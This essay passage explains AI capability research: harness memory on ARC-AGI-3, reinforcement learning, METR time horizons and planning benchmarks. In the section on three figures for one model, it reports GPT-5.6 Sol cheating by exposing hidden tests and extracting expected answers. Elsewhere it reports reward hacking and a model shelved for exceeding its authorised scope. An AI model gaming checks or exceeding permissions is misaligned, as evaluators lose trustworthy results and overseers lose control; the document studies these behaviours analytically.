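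OpenAI had worked out in July why this matters so much. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and kept only a record of past actions and some brief notes, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest material once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. That is about 42 screens, at one character for each of a grid's 4,096 squares, and games can run to hundreds of screens. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old material instead of deleting it, raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut the amount of text it generated to about a sixth.

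The effect was larger still for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. A model on that setting presumably has little private reasoning to keep, so much of the gain probably came from a better record of what had happened. TNW also corrected its own earlier comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent. On the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

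Whether the adapter is fair depends on whether the aim is to compare models or to evaluate whole systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that testers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both the Standard score and the adapter score. The Standard score is better for comparing models because it also tests how well each decides what to write down. The adapter score is better evidence of whether a whole system, including its harness, can adapt to games like these.

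Astra can adapt and keep what it learns, and it needs few actions to do so. In the adapter at maximum reasoning, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to win, but reports that this was wrong. In the Standard harness, Astra invented a compact notation for its notes. One entry gave the player's coordinates, followed by "empty, facing west", meaning that the player was carrying nothing and pointing west. However, the 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

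Another way to supply memory is to have the model write its theory of the game as a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that does this in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The harness checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far and uses the program to search for a plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it scored 99 per cent without any change to their weights. The result is self-reported and covers only the public games. The researchers also used another model to rerun games that had gone badly, and kept the better score. Gains from a harness can also fail to transfer to other games. When testers working with Duke University gave Opus 4.6 a harness handmade for one known game, it scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one.

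### What the games leave out

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change and says the model cleared the bar set by ARC-AGI-3. It does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. It plans its next test for early 2027, and Faisal says the test will concern the invention of new ideas.

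Chollet's definition adjusts for priors and experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions taken in the game and leaves out any practice the model had during training. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public, so the model could have trained on similar puzzles, though nobody has shown that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It could state the hidden rules of one game built on common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below the older model on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Astra's near-perfect score on games it had never seen is strong evidence that it can adapt within this kind of game, but how far that ability extends beyond such games is less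 clear.

The games also test retention only over a short period. A player at level 6 has to remember what it learned on level 1, but the Standard harness keeps notes only within a single game, and Astra's weights do not change during play.

### Weeks on the job

A new employee is usually better at the job in the fourth week than in the first. To test whether an agent also improves, researchers would need to give it the same kind of work for a month without changing its weights or harness, then compare it with a fresh copy that lacks its notes. Most tests published in 2026 instead measure how long or difficult a task an agent can complete.

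The nearest thing to an extended trial on a real job took place in the spring of 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, with a tool for keeping notes. Claude learned some things, such as how to find suppliers for unusual requests. But when an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff, Claude agreed, announced that it would end the discounts, and was offering them again within days.

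A second phase later that year went much better. Newer models helped, as did the tools and compulsory procedures that people added after studying the failures, but changes made by people don't count as adaptation by the system. The trial involved one shop and a model far weaker than current ones, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how serious it is now.

### Do the weights have to change?

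The podcaster and writer Dwarkesh Patel argued for lasting changes in a 2025 essay. He asks the reader to imagine teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away after a mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Patel thinks a language model with notes is in the same position, and that this explains why such models are less useful at work than their test scores suggest. A widely discussed 2025 assessment gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories.

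Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is less convinced that this is a barrier. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he suggested that broad training and learning from a very long input might together cover most of what people learn on the job. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person several days of nonstop reading.

Amodei's side has the stronger position in principle. Turing's universal machine can take on new tasks without changing its own rules, and so could a model that read and wrote its notes perfectly. But a real model may still be slow or unskilled at using its notes. Playing the saxophone is a hard case because much of the skill consists of fine distinctions and quick movements that are very hard to write down. Visual skill may be similar, since notes are unlikely to teach a network to see what its encoder leaves out.

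Results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the strong form of Patel's view, that a system with fixed weights cannot learn from experience in any way that matters. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games faster than most people do, and the last 37 points came from better memory, without new training. But the rules of these games are unusually easy to put into words or code. The lessons of a month at work are often vaguer, they conflict, and there are too many to fit in the model's input. The model must then retrieve the right lesson at the right moment, and the shopkeeper's discounts went wrong at this step.

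The most likely arrangement combines notes with changes to the model's weights. An agent could work from its notes during the day, and its developers could periodically train the useful lessons into its weights, much as McClelland and colleagues thought the hippocampus trains the cortex. Methods for doing this without much forgetting exist on a small scale. The remaining difficulty is that people learn different things in different jobs. A company that gave each of a million customers a separate copy of a 70-billion-weight model would have to store 140 gigabytes per customer. Add-ons with 1 per cent as many weights would reduce that to 1.4 gigabytes, but the company would still have to check a million slightly different models for unintended changes.

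## Can artificial systems pursue goals over long tasks?

To do a job for a month, an employee needs memory, but also has to keep working towards the same results when suppliers let them down and the usual methods stop working. The psychologist William James gave a simple test for this ability in *The Principles of Psychology* (James, 1918), a textbook first published in 1890.

Iron filings near a magnet fly straight to it. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card forever and never go around its edge. Their path is fixed, so whether they reach the magnet depends on what is in the way. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if there is a wall between them, he climbs it or finds a way around, because he can change his path while keeping the same goal.

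James also took an example from laboratory work on frogs. A frog without a brain will wipe acid off its right knee with its right foot, and if the experimenter amputates that foot, the frog will often use the left one. James treated the choice of means to an end as the mark of a mind, but his contemporaries disagreed about whether such a frog felt anything. We can test whether a system pursues a goal without settling whether it feels anything. We block its usual path and see whether it reaches the same result by another.

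A thermostat barely passes. If someone opens a window, it leaves the boiler on for longer and the room stays near 20 degrees. But it can only switch the boiler on and off, so if the boiler breaks down, it behaves like the filings and leaves the switch on indefinitely. A chess program does much better because it can answer any legal move with a new route to checkmate, though it can do nothing if its opponent cheats by removing its queen from the board. An agent built on a language model can get round a wider range of obstacles. For example, if it has to book a train ticket and the website is down, it can try another site or write to the station. Passing is therefore a matter of degree, and for long tasks it matters how many obstacles in a row the system can get past.

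### Learning from reward

Engineers can build a goal into a thermostat, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees. To train a neural network to pursue a goal, they often use reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. The reward is a number that measures success. The system's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The *value* of a situation is the total reward the system will receive on average from then on, with later rewards counting for less.

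Suppose a robot crosses a floor of squares and earns a reward of 1 for the move that takes it through the exit, and 0 for every other move. With a discount of 0.9, each extra move needed to reach the exit multiplies a square's value by 0.9. A square one move from the exit is worth 1, a square two moves away 0.9, and a square three moves away 0.81. The robot starts without these values and has to estimate them.

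Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton described in 1988, improves the estimate for one square by using the estimate for the next:

new value = old value + step × (reward + discount × next value − old value)

Suppose the estimate for the square three moves from the exit is 0.5. The robot moves to the next square, which has a value of 0.9, and gets no reward. The part in brackets is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31. With a step size of 0.1, the new value is 0.5 + 0.031 = 0.531. The next visit raises it to about 0.559, and later visits bring it close to 0.81. The robot corrects its estimate without waiting to reach the exit, so over many trips the value of the exit spreads back to squares far from it.

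The program can turn values into a policy by keeping a value for each action in each square and taking the action with the highest value. This can produce a habit that does badly on James's test. Suppose going forward has a value of 0.81 and a six-move detour has a value of 0.59, and someone then builds a wall across the direct route. Each time the robot drives into the wall, it stays on the same square, and the rule lowers the value of going forward by only 1 per cent. The robot will hit the wall 32 times before the detour has the higher value. A robot that could search for a plan, or rehearse in a learned simulator, might need to hit it only once.

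Developers also use reinforcement learning on language models. In one common method, a model makes several attempts at a task such as repairing a program, and an automatic check gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above the average, so training makes the choices in them more likely. The six failures are 0.25 below it, so training makes the choices in them less likely, by a smaller amount. Long tasks are difficult for this method because a single reward at the end covers thousands of choices and doesn't show which ones mattered.

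Reinforcement learning also needs a quick way to check whether an attempt succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the method has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply to tasks where success is ill-defined or slow to appear, such as choosing a new direction for research.

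### From producing text to acting

A language model produces only text, so the harness has to turn some of that text into actions. It does this in a loop:

1. The harness gives the model the task, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model writes an action, such as a command to run a program's tests.
3. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the record.
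4. The model checks the result against the task and either writes another action or declares the task finished.

An agent repairing a program might run forty tests, find that three fail, change a line and run them again. If a different test now fails, the error message goes into the record and affects what the model writes next. The agent gets around unforeseen obstacles in the same way. Errors such as a missing file or a website that is down reach the model as text, and people have written a great deal about how to handle them.

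Agents have difficulty keeping this up over a long task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that they often have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for a single step. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors applies to actions as well as words, so success depends heavily on the checking in step 4. Suppose a task takes 200 actions and the agent has a 2 per cent chance of making a serious mistake in each. If it never notices its mistakes, it has less than a 2 per cent chance of completing the task correctly. If it catches and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its chance rises to 67 per cent.

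### Timing tasks on people

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, developed the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time a person needs for tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

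METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, with much the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which for times of 1, 2 and 4 hours is 2 hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. Each agent attempts each task six times.

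METR next fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success for tasks of each length. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply the chance falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), relays METR's original figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two points make k about 0.81. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 26 per cent chance on an eight-hour task, and puts its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

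The 80% horizon is so much shorter because length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third. Its success rate reaches 80% only at lengths so short that few tasks are too hard for it.

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 to 214 minutes. The first four values in the table come from that round. In March METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that had inflated the values for recent models by up to about a fifth.

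| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested in March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Between 2019 and early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, growing 3.3-fold each year. More recent estimates put the doubling time near four months, or eightfold growth each year. METR gives only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview because METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

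The same proportional increase on this scale can be easier to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have been easier to achieve than it looks on METR's chart.

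The figures also come from a particular kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth in other areas but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

### Three figures for one model

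METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and the result depended mostly on how cheating is counted. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests the model was supposed to pass without seeing. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

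METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the plausible range ran from 13 hours to 11,400, or more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

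By James's test, an agent that broke into the scoring system was very good at pursuing a goal, because it found another route when the direct one was difficult. But its fixed goal was a high score, while METR wanted it to solve the task.

### The measured goal and the intended one

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and the reward is only a measure of what people want. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets. The program steered its boat in circles through a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average.

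Better checking helps, but it can also teach a system to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 each time a program passes its tests. If its honest repairs pass 60 per cent of the time and a trick that copies out the expected answers passes 95 per cent of the time, training will strengthen the trick. If the developers catch the trick half the time and then give no reward, its average reward falls to 0.475, below the 0.6 for honest repair. But a subtler trick that passes just as often and is caught one time in ten averages 0.855, so the system may learn that one instead. METR raises the same worry about real models. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was open enough for people to detect, but writes that a sharp drop in such misbehaviour in later models could mean that they had learned to evade detection.

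A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end. Like the network that recognised buses by their colour, it had learned something that matched the intended goal in every training example. We can expose this mistake with a version of James's test, by changing the conditions and seeing which goal the program still pursues.

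The same gap matters when an agent has real permissions. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a new model after internal tests, partly because it did not reliably stay within the scope people had authorised.

### Agents on real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with complete instructions, need no background knowledge of a company or its code, and produce results that a program can score. METR compares an agent's performance with that of a new employee or a freelancer, who would be slower than someone familiar with the project. It has also found that agents do markedly worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

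The most detailed figures on real work come from OpenAI, whose researchers use its agents every day. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

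OpenAI published a sequel in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, it estimates that between March and October the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. They did best at monitoring training runs, succeeding 79 per cent of the time, but succeeded only 25 per cent of the time at writing software to run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that some of the improvement may be due to researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

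These horizons look far shorter at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tests would be 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is rough, because he adjusted OpenAI's figure himself and extrapolated METR's trend beyond the models it has measured. Part of the gap also comes from who is timed, since a task that takes METR's freelancers several hours might take an insider a fraction of that.

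OpenAI's figures suggest another reason. In October, the success rate was 46 per cent, and it fell only to 35 per cent for tasks about twice as long. When success declines that slowly with length, only very short tasks reach 80 per cent. Many of the failures must have causes other than length, such as vague instructions or faulty tools. Naam is right that a horizon of many hours on METR's tasks does not mean that anyone can leave an agent alone with a real job for that long. But his figure of 16 minutes would be equally misleading as a summary of agents that complete a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided.

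Open-ended work is even harder for agents, because they must also decide what would count as a good result. METR reported new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and Newsroom America describes two of its tests that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The exponential growth still continued on tasks with answers that a program can check.

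This pattern fits what researchers at the companies report. OpenAI researchers complained that agents lack research taste and hand in work that looks finished but contains mistakes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff told METR that research advances mainly through people using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

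### Goals of one's own

In all these cases people gave the agent its task. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks this will always be true of every algorithm. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) bases its argument on how living things stay alive. A cell continually makes its own proteins, fats and membranes, which keep it going so that it can make more. Its goal of continuing to exist therefore comes from its own activity. A bacterium that swims towards food is acting on its own behalf. People supply an algorithm's instructions, objectives and data, so in Jaeger's view it acts on someone else's behalf or does not act at all, and putting it in a robot would not change this.

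One reply to Jaeger is that agents constantly set their own goals. An agent repairing a program, for example, will look for a missing file without being told to. Jaeger can answer that such goals are only steps towards one that a person imposed. He accepts that algorithms can have purposes and even choose between tasks without direct human intervention, but he attributes these abilities to the people who built and trained them.

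A stronger reply is that our own goals may fail the same test. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that people's purposes are derived too, since natural selection shaped us as machines for preserving genes. If an outside origin disqualifies a goal, it also disqualifies the goals that hunger gives us. Jaeger's best defence is that an organism keeps remaking itself, whatever its history, and present computers do not. This is a real difference in how a system came by its goals and what it risks by failing, but it has no direct bearing on how well the system pursues them. An employee who follows a manager's instructions can do excellent work, and Jaeger himself allows that algorithms may outdo people at specific tasks.

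His argument makes one prediction about performance, which is that algorithms should do badly where nobody has specified the problem. He lists seven features of general intelligence and thinks that only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning can be formalized. The other four include adjusting one's own goals and dealing with ill-defined situations. The failures on METR's tests of judgement seem to support the prediction. The ARC-AGI-3 games count against it, because GPT-6 Astra works out the objective without being told, although each game does have a definite objective to find.

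The failures could also have a narrower explanation, that developers have had no quick way to reward good judgement. If that is the whole difficulty, models should improve at such tasks as developers find better ways to score them, whereas on Jaeger's account the gap should remain. METR published those tests only in November 2026, so there is no trend yet to show which explanation is right.

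## Can artificial systems plan when the facts are known?

Planning means finding the actions that lead to a goal before carrying any of them out. An agent repairing a program can act first and correct its mistakes afterwards, but planning matters when a wrong step is hard or impossible to undo. In classical planning, the simplest version, the planner knows the starting situation completely and every action always has the same effect.

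### A delivery worked by hand

*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) defines a classical planning problem as a set of possible states, a starting state, one or more goal states, and actions that lead from one state to another at some cost. Most actions also have preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible.

Suppose a road runs from a depot through a village to an office. A van is in the village, a parcel is at the depot, and the goal is to have the parcel at the office. There are three kinds of action:

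- Drive: the van moves to the next place along the road.
- Load: if the van and the parcel are in the same place, the parcel goes into the van.
- Unload: if the parcel is in the van, it comes out wherever the van is.

The van can be in three places and the parcel in four, counting the van itself, so there are 12 states. A program can find a plan by search. It lists every state reachable in one action, then every state reachable from those, and skips any it has already listed. The van can first drive to the depot or to the office. From the office it can only return to the village, which leads to a state already listed, so that branch ends. At the depot it can load the parcel, and three more actions (drive, drive, unload) complete the plan.

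This method soon becomes hopeless. With ten places and ten parcels there are 10 × 11^10 states, or about 260 billion, and with twenty parcels about 7 × 10^21. The number of possible plans grows just as fast. With five possible actions at every step, there are about 95 trillion sequences of twenty actions and 10^28 sequences of forty.

### Estimating the distance to the goal

Planners avoid most of these states by using a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal. For the single parcel, we can add the distance from the van to the parcel, the distance from the parcel to the office, and one action each for loading and unloading. At the start this gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. Driving to the depot lowers the estimate to 4, while driving to the office raises it to 6.

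Greedy best-first search always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. In the example, it goes straight to the goal without exploring anything beyond the office. In a large problem, a branch it skips might contain billions of states.

The estimate is exact for one parcel, but an exact estimate is usually as hard to compute as the plan itself. If two parcels must go from the depot to the office, adding their separate estimates gives 10, although seven actions are enough because the van can carry both. A rough heuristic can send the search in the wrong direction for a while. If the number of states is finite, greedy search will still eventually find a plan or establish that none exists, but the plan may be longer than necessary. A* search adds the number of actions taken so far to the estimate. It finds the shortest plan as long as the estimate never exceeds the fewest actions still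 needed.

No known heuristic makes every planning problem easy, and there probably isn't one. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that when states are lists of true-or-false facts, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as any other problem in it. Since PSPACE includes all of NP, a fast method for every planning problem would also solve SAT quickly.

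Planning looks even harder than SAT, because the solution itself may be very long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and about a trillion for forty.

But a hard class of problems can contain easy ones, as SAT does. If any plan will do, a van can deliver the parcels one after another, however many there are, but finding the shortest route is difficult.

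### Searching by playing

For the board game Go, programmers tried for decades to write a good heuristic and failed. Both players can see the whole board, so the facts are known, but a player's plan has to allow for the opponent's replies. Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in a Go program in 2006, estimates how good a move is by playing on from it many times. Each round has four steps:

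1. Select. Starting from the current position, follow promising moves through the positions examined so far.
2. Expand. Add one new position.
3. Simulate. Play on from there with quick, often random moves until the game ends.
4. Update. Add the result to the tally of every move on the path.

The difficulty in the first step is to divide the effort between moves that have done well and moves that the program has hardly tried. A formula that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in the same year gives each move the score

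w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is how many of those games it won, N is the number of visits to the position, ln is the natural logarithm, and c sets how much to explore. Suppose c is 1.4 and the program has visited a position 100 times. It tried move A 80 times and won 48, and tried move B 20 times and won 10. A scores 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94 and B scores 0.50 + 0.67 = 1.17, so the program tries B next, although A has won more often. Each further try shrinks B's bonus, so B will keep getting attention only if it starts to win. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most.

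AlphaGo added neural networks that suggest moves and estimate who is winning. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, dropped the random games and relied on its network's estimates. It also multiplied the exploration bonus for each move by the probability the network gave that move, so it spent little time on moves that looked bad. Looking ahead added a great deal to what the network had learned to recognise. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

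### "Language models can't plan"

A language model that writes out a plan has no such built-in search procedure. Starting in 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University tested whether models could plan anyway. Many of their problems came from Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. In 2023 the best model, GPT-4, wrote a correct plan about 12 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers disguised Blocksworld by giving its actions unrelated names such as "attack" and "feast", GPT-4 failed almost every time. A classical planner does equally well with any names, because it uses only the actions' preconditions and effects.

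The researchers concluded that the models were recalling text that resembled plans. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports that later studies found models had great difficulty correcting their own plans and gained little from writing out their reasoning step by step. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan by themselves but can help by proposing plans for a reliable program to check.

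Results began to improve that autumn. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, solved 97.8 per cent of the group's standard Blocksworld problems, which have at most five blocks, but only about 24 per cent of problems with 6 to 20 blocks.

### A model against the competition winners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used far larger problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, or kinds of problem, from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some needed plans of more than a thousand steps.

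Each model received each task in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, along with two solved examples from other domains. It had one attempt and no tools. A program called VAL checked every step of its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task. The researchers then repeated the whole test with every name replaced by a random string. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 360.

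| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner, competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner, competition winner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner, common baseline) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5's scores of zero suggest that the early studies were right about the models they tested. But the limit they found was not permanent, since GPT-5 solved 205 of the same tasks, and one of its plans had 1,729 steps.

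Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is less secure than the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Each model had only one attempt per task, and the total depends on which domains the test includes, so another mix could easily have reversed the order. Gemini solved 36 more tasks than the planner across two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. Childsnack involves making and serving sandwiches to children, some of whom have allergies. In Spanner, someone has to collect enough spanners on the way to a gate to tighten all the nuts there. Both can be solved with a simple recipe that works at any size, and Corrêa and colleagues note that models excel where actions follow a repetitive pattern. The planner was 15 tasks ahead in Rovers, where several vehicles share out scientific work, and nine ahead in Miconic, which involves scheduling a lift.

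The test with random names shows how much a model relies on what words mean. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks with random names, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6 per cent fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the original domain, for example by identifying Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes, from the structure of its rules. It did this in four of the domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) and never in the other four. Yet it solved seven fewer tasks overall in each group. It should have done much worse in the domains it did not recognise if its success had depended on recalling familiar ones. It may still have learned general methods from similar problems in training, but so have people who are good at planning.

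The language models used far more computing power than the planners. A classical planner runs on a single processor core and often finishes within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory. With even a small part of those resources, the planners might have solved more tasks. A language model is usually an expensive way to solve a problem that a company already has in PDDL.

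The test also accepted any valid plan, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which always works but may waste many moves. Classical planners are still much better at finding the shortest possible plan. A model's plan also isn't guaranteed to be valid, so the user still needs a program like VAL to check it.

### The illusion of thinking

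In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which seemed to show a firm limit. They gave reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 four kinds of puzzle and gradually made the puzzles larger. On each kind, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. For the Tower of Hanoi, the fall began at seven or eight disks. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they had room for more, and giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

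Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus. He argued that some answers were too long for the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens can hold the 4,095 moves of a 12-disk puzzle but not the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk one. He also objected to the scoring of River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the Apple team had counted the models' answers as failures. When Lawsen asked models for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, nearly all the programs worked, though he ran only a few trials.

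The Apple team accepted part of this criticism and removed the impossible crossings and the largest towers, but their main result still held. An eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40 of 255. The models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings.

An independent replication supported each side on one puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of the answer could not be the problem. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. In River Crossing, a puzzle's size was a poor guide to its difficulty. The model reliably solved solvable puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, but it had the most trouble with four or five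 pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

Corrêa and colleagues' results count heavily against the Apple team's suggestion that such models may face fundamental barriers. Within a year, newer models were writing valid plans of several hundred steps without tools, even for problems with meaningless names. Their accuracy still falls as problems grow, but so does a classical planner's. Scorpion Maidu left 126 of the 360 tasks unsolved within its limits, which doesn't mean that its search is an illusion. Since planning is PSPACE-complete, every system with limited resources will probably fail at some size. The Apple team's stronger evidence was that models could not reliably follow an algorithm they were given, which a conventional program of a few lines does perfectly.

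### Leaving the search to a solver

The obvious response is to let the model write that program. Shojaee and colleagues did not allow this because they wanted to study the model's own reasoning, and they compared writing a program to using software in a mathematics exam. The restriction is reasonable for their purpose. But a language model with a solver attached is also an artificial system, so it counts if the question is whether an artificial system can plan.

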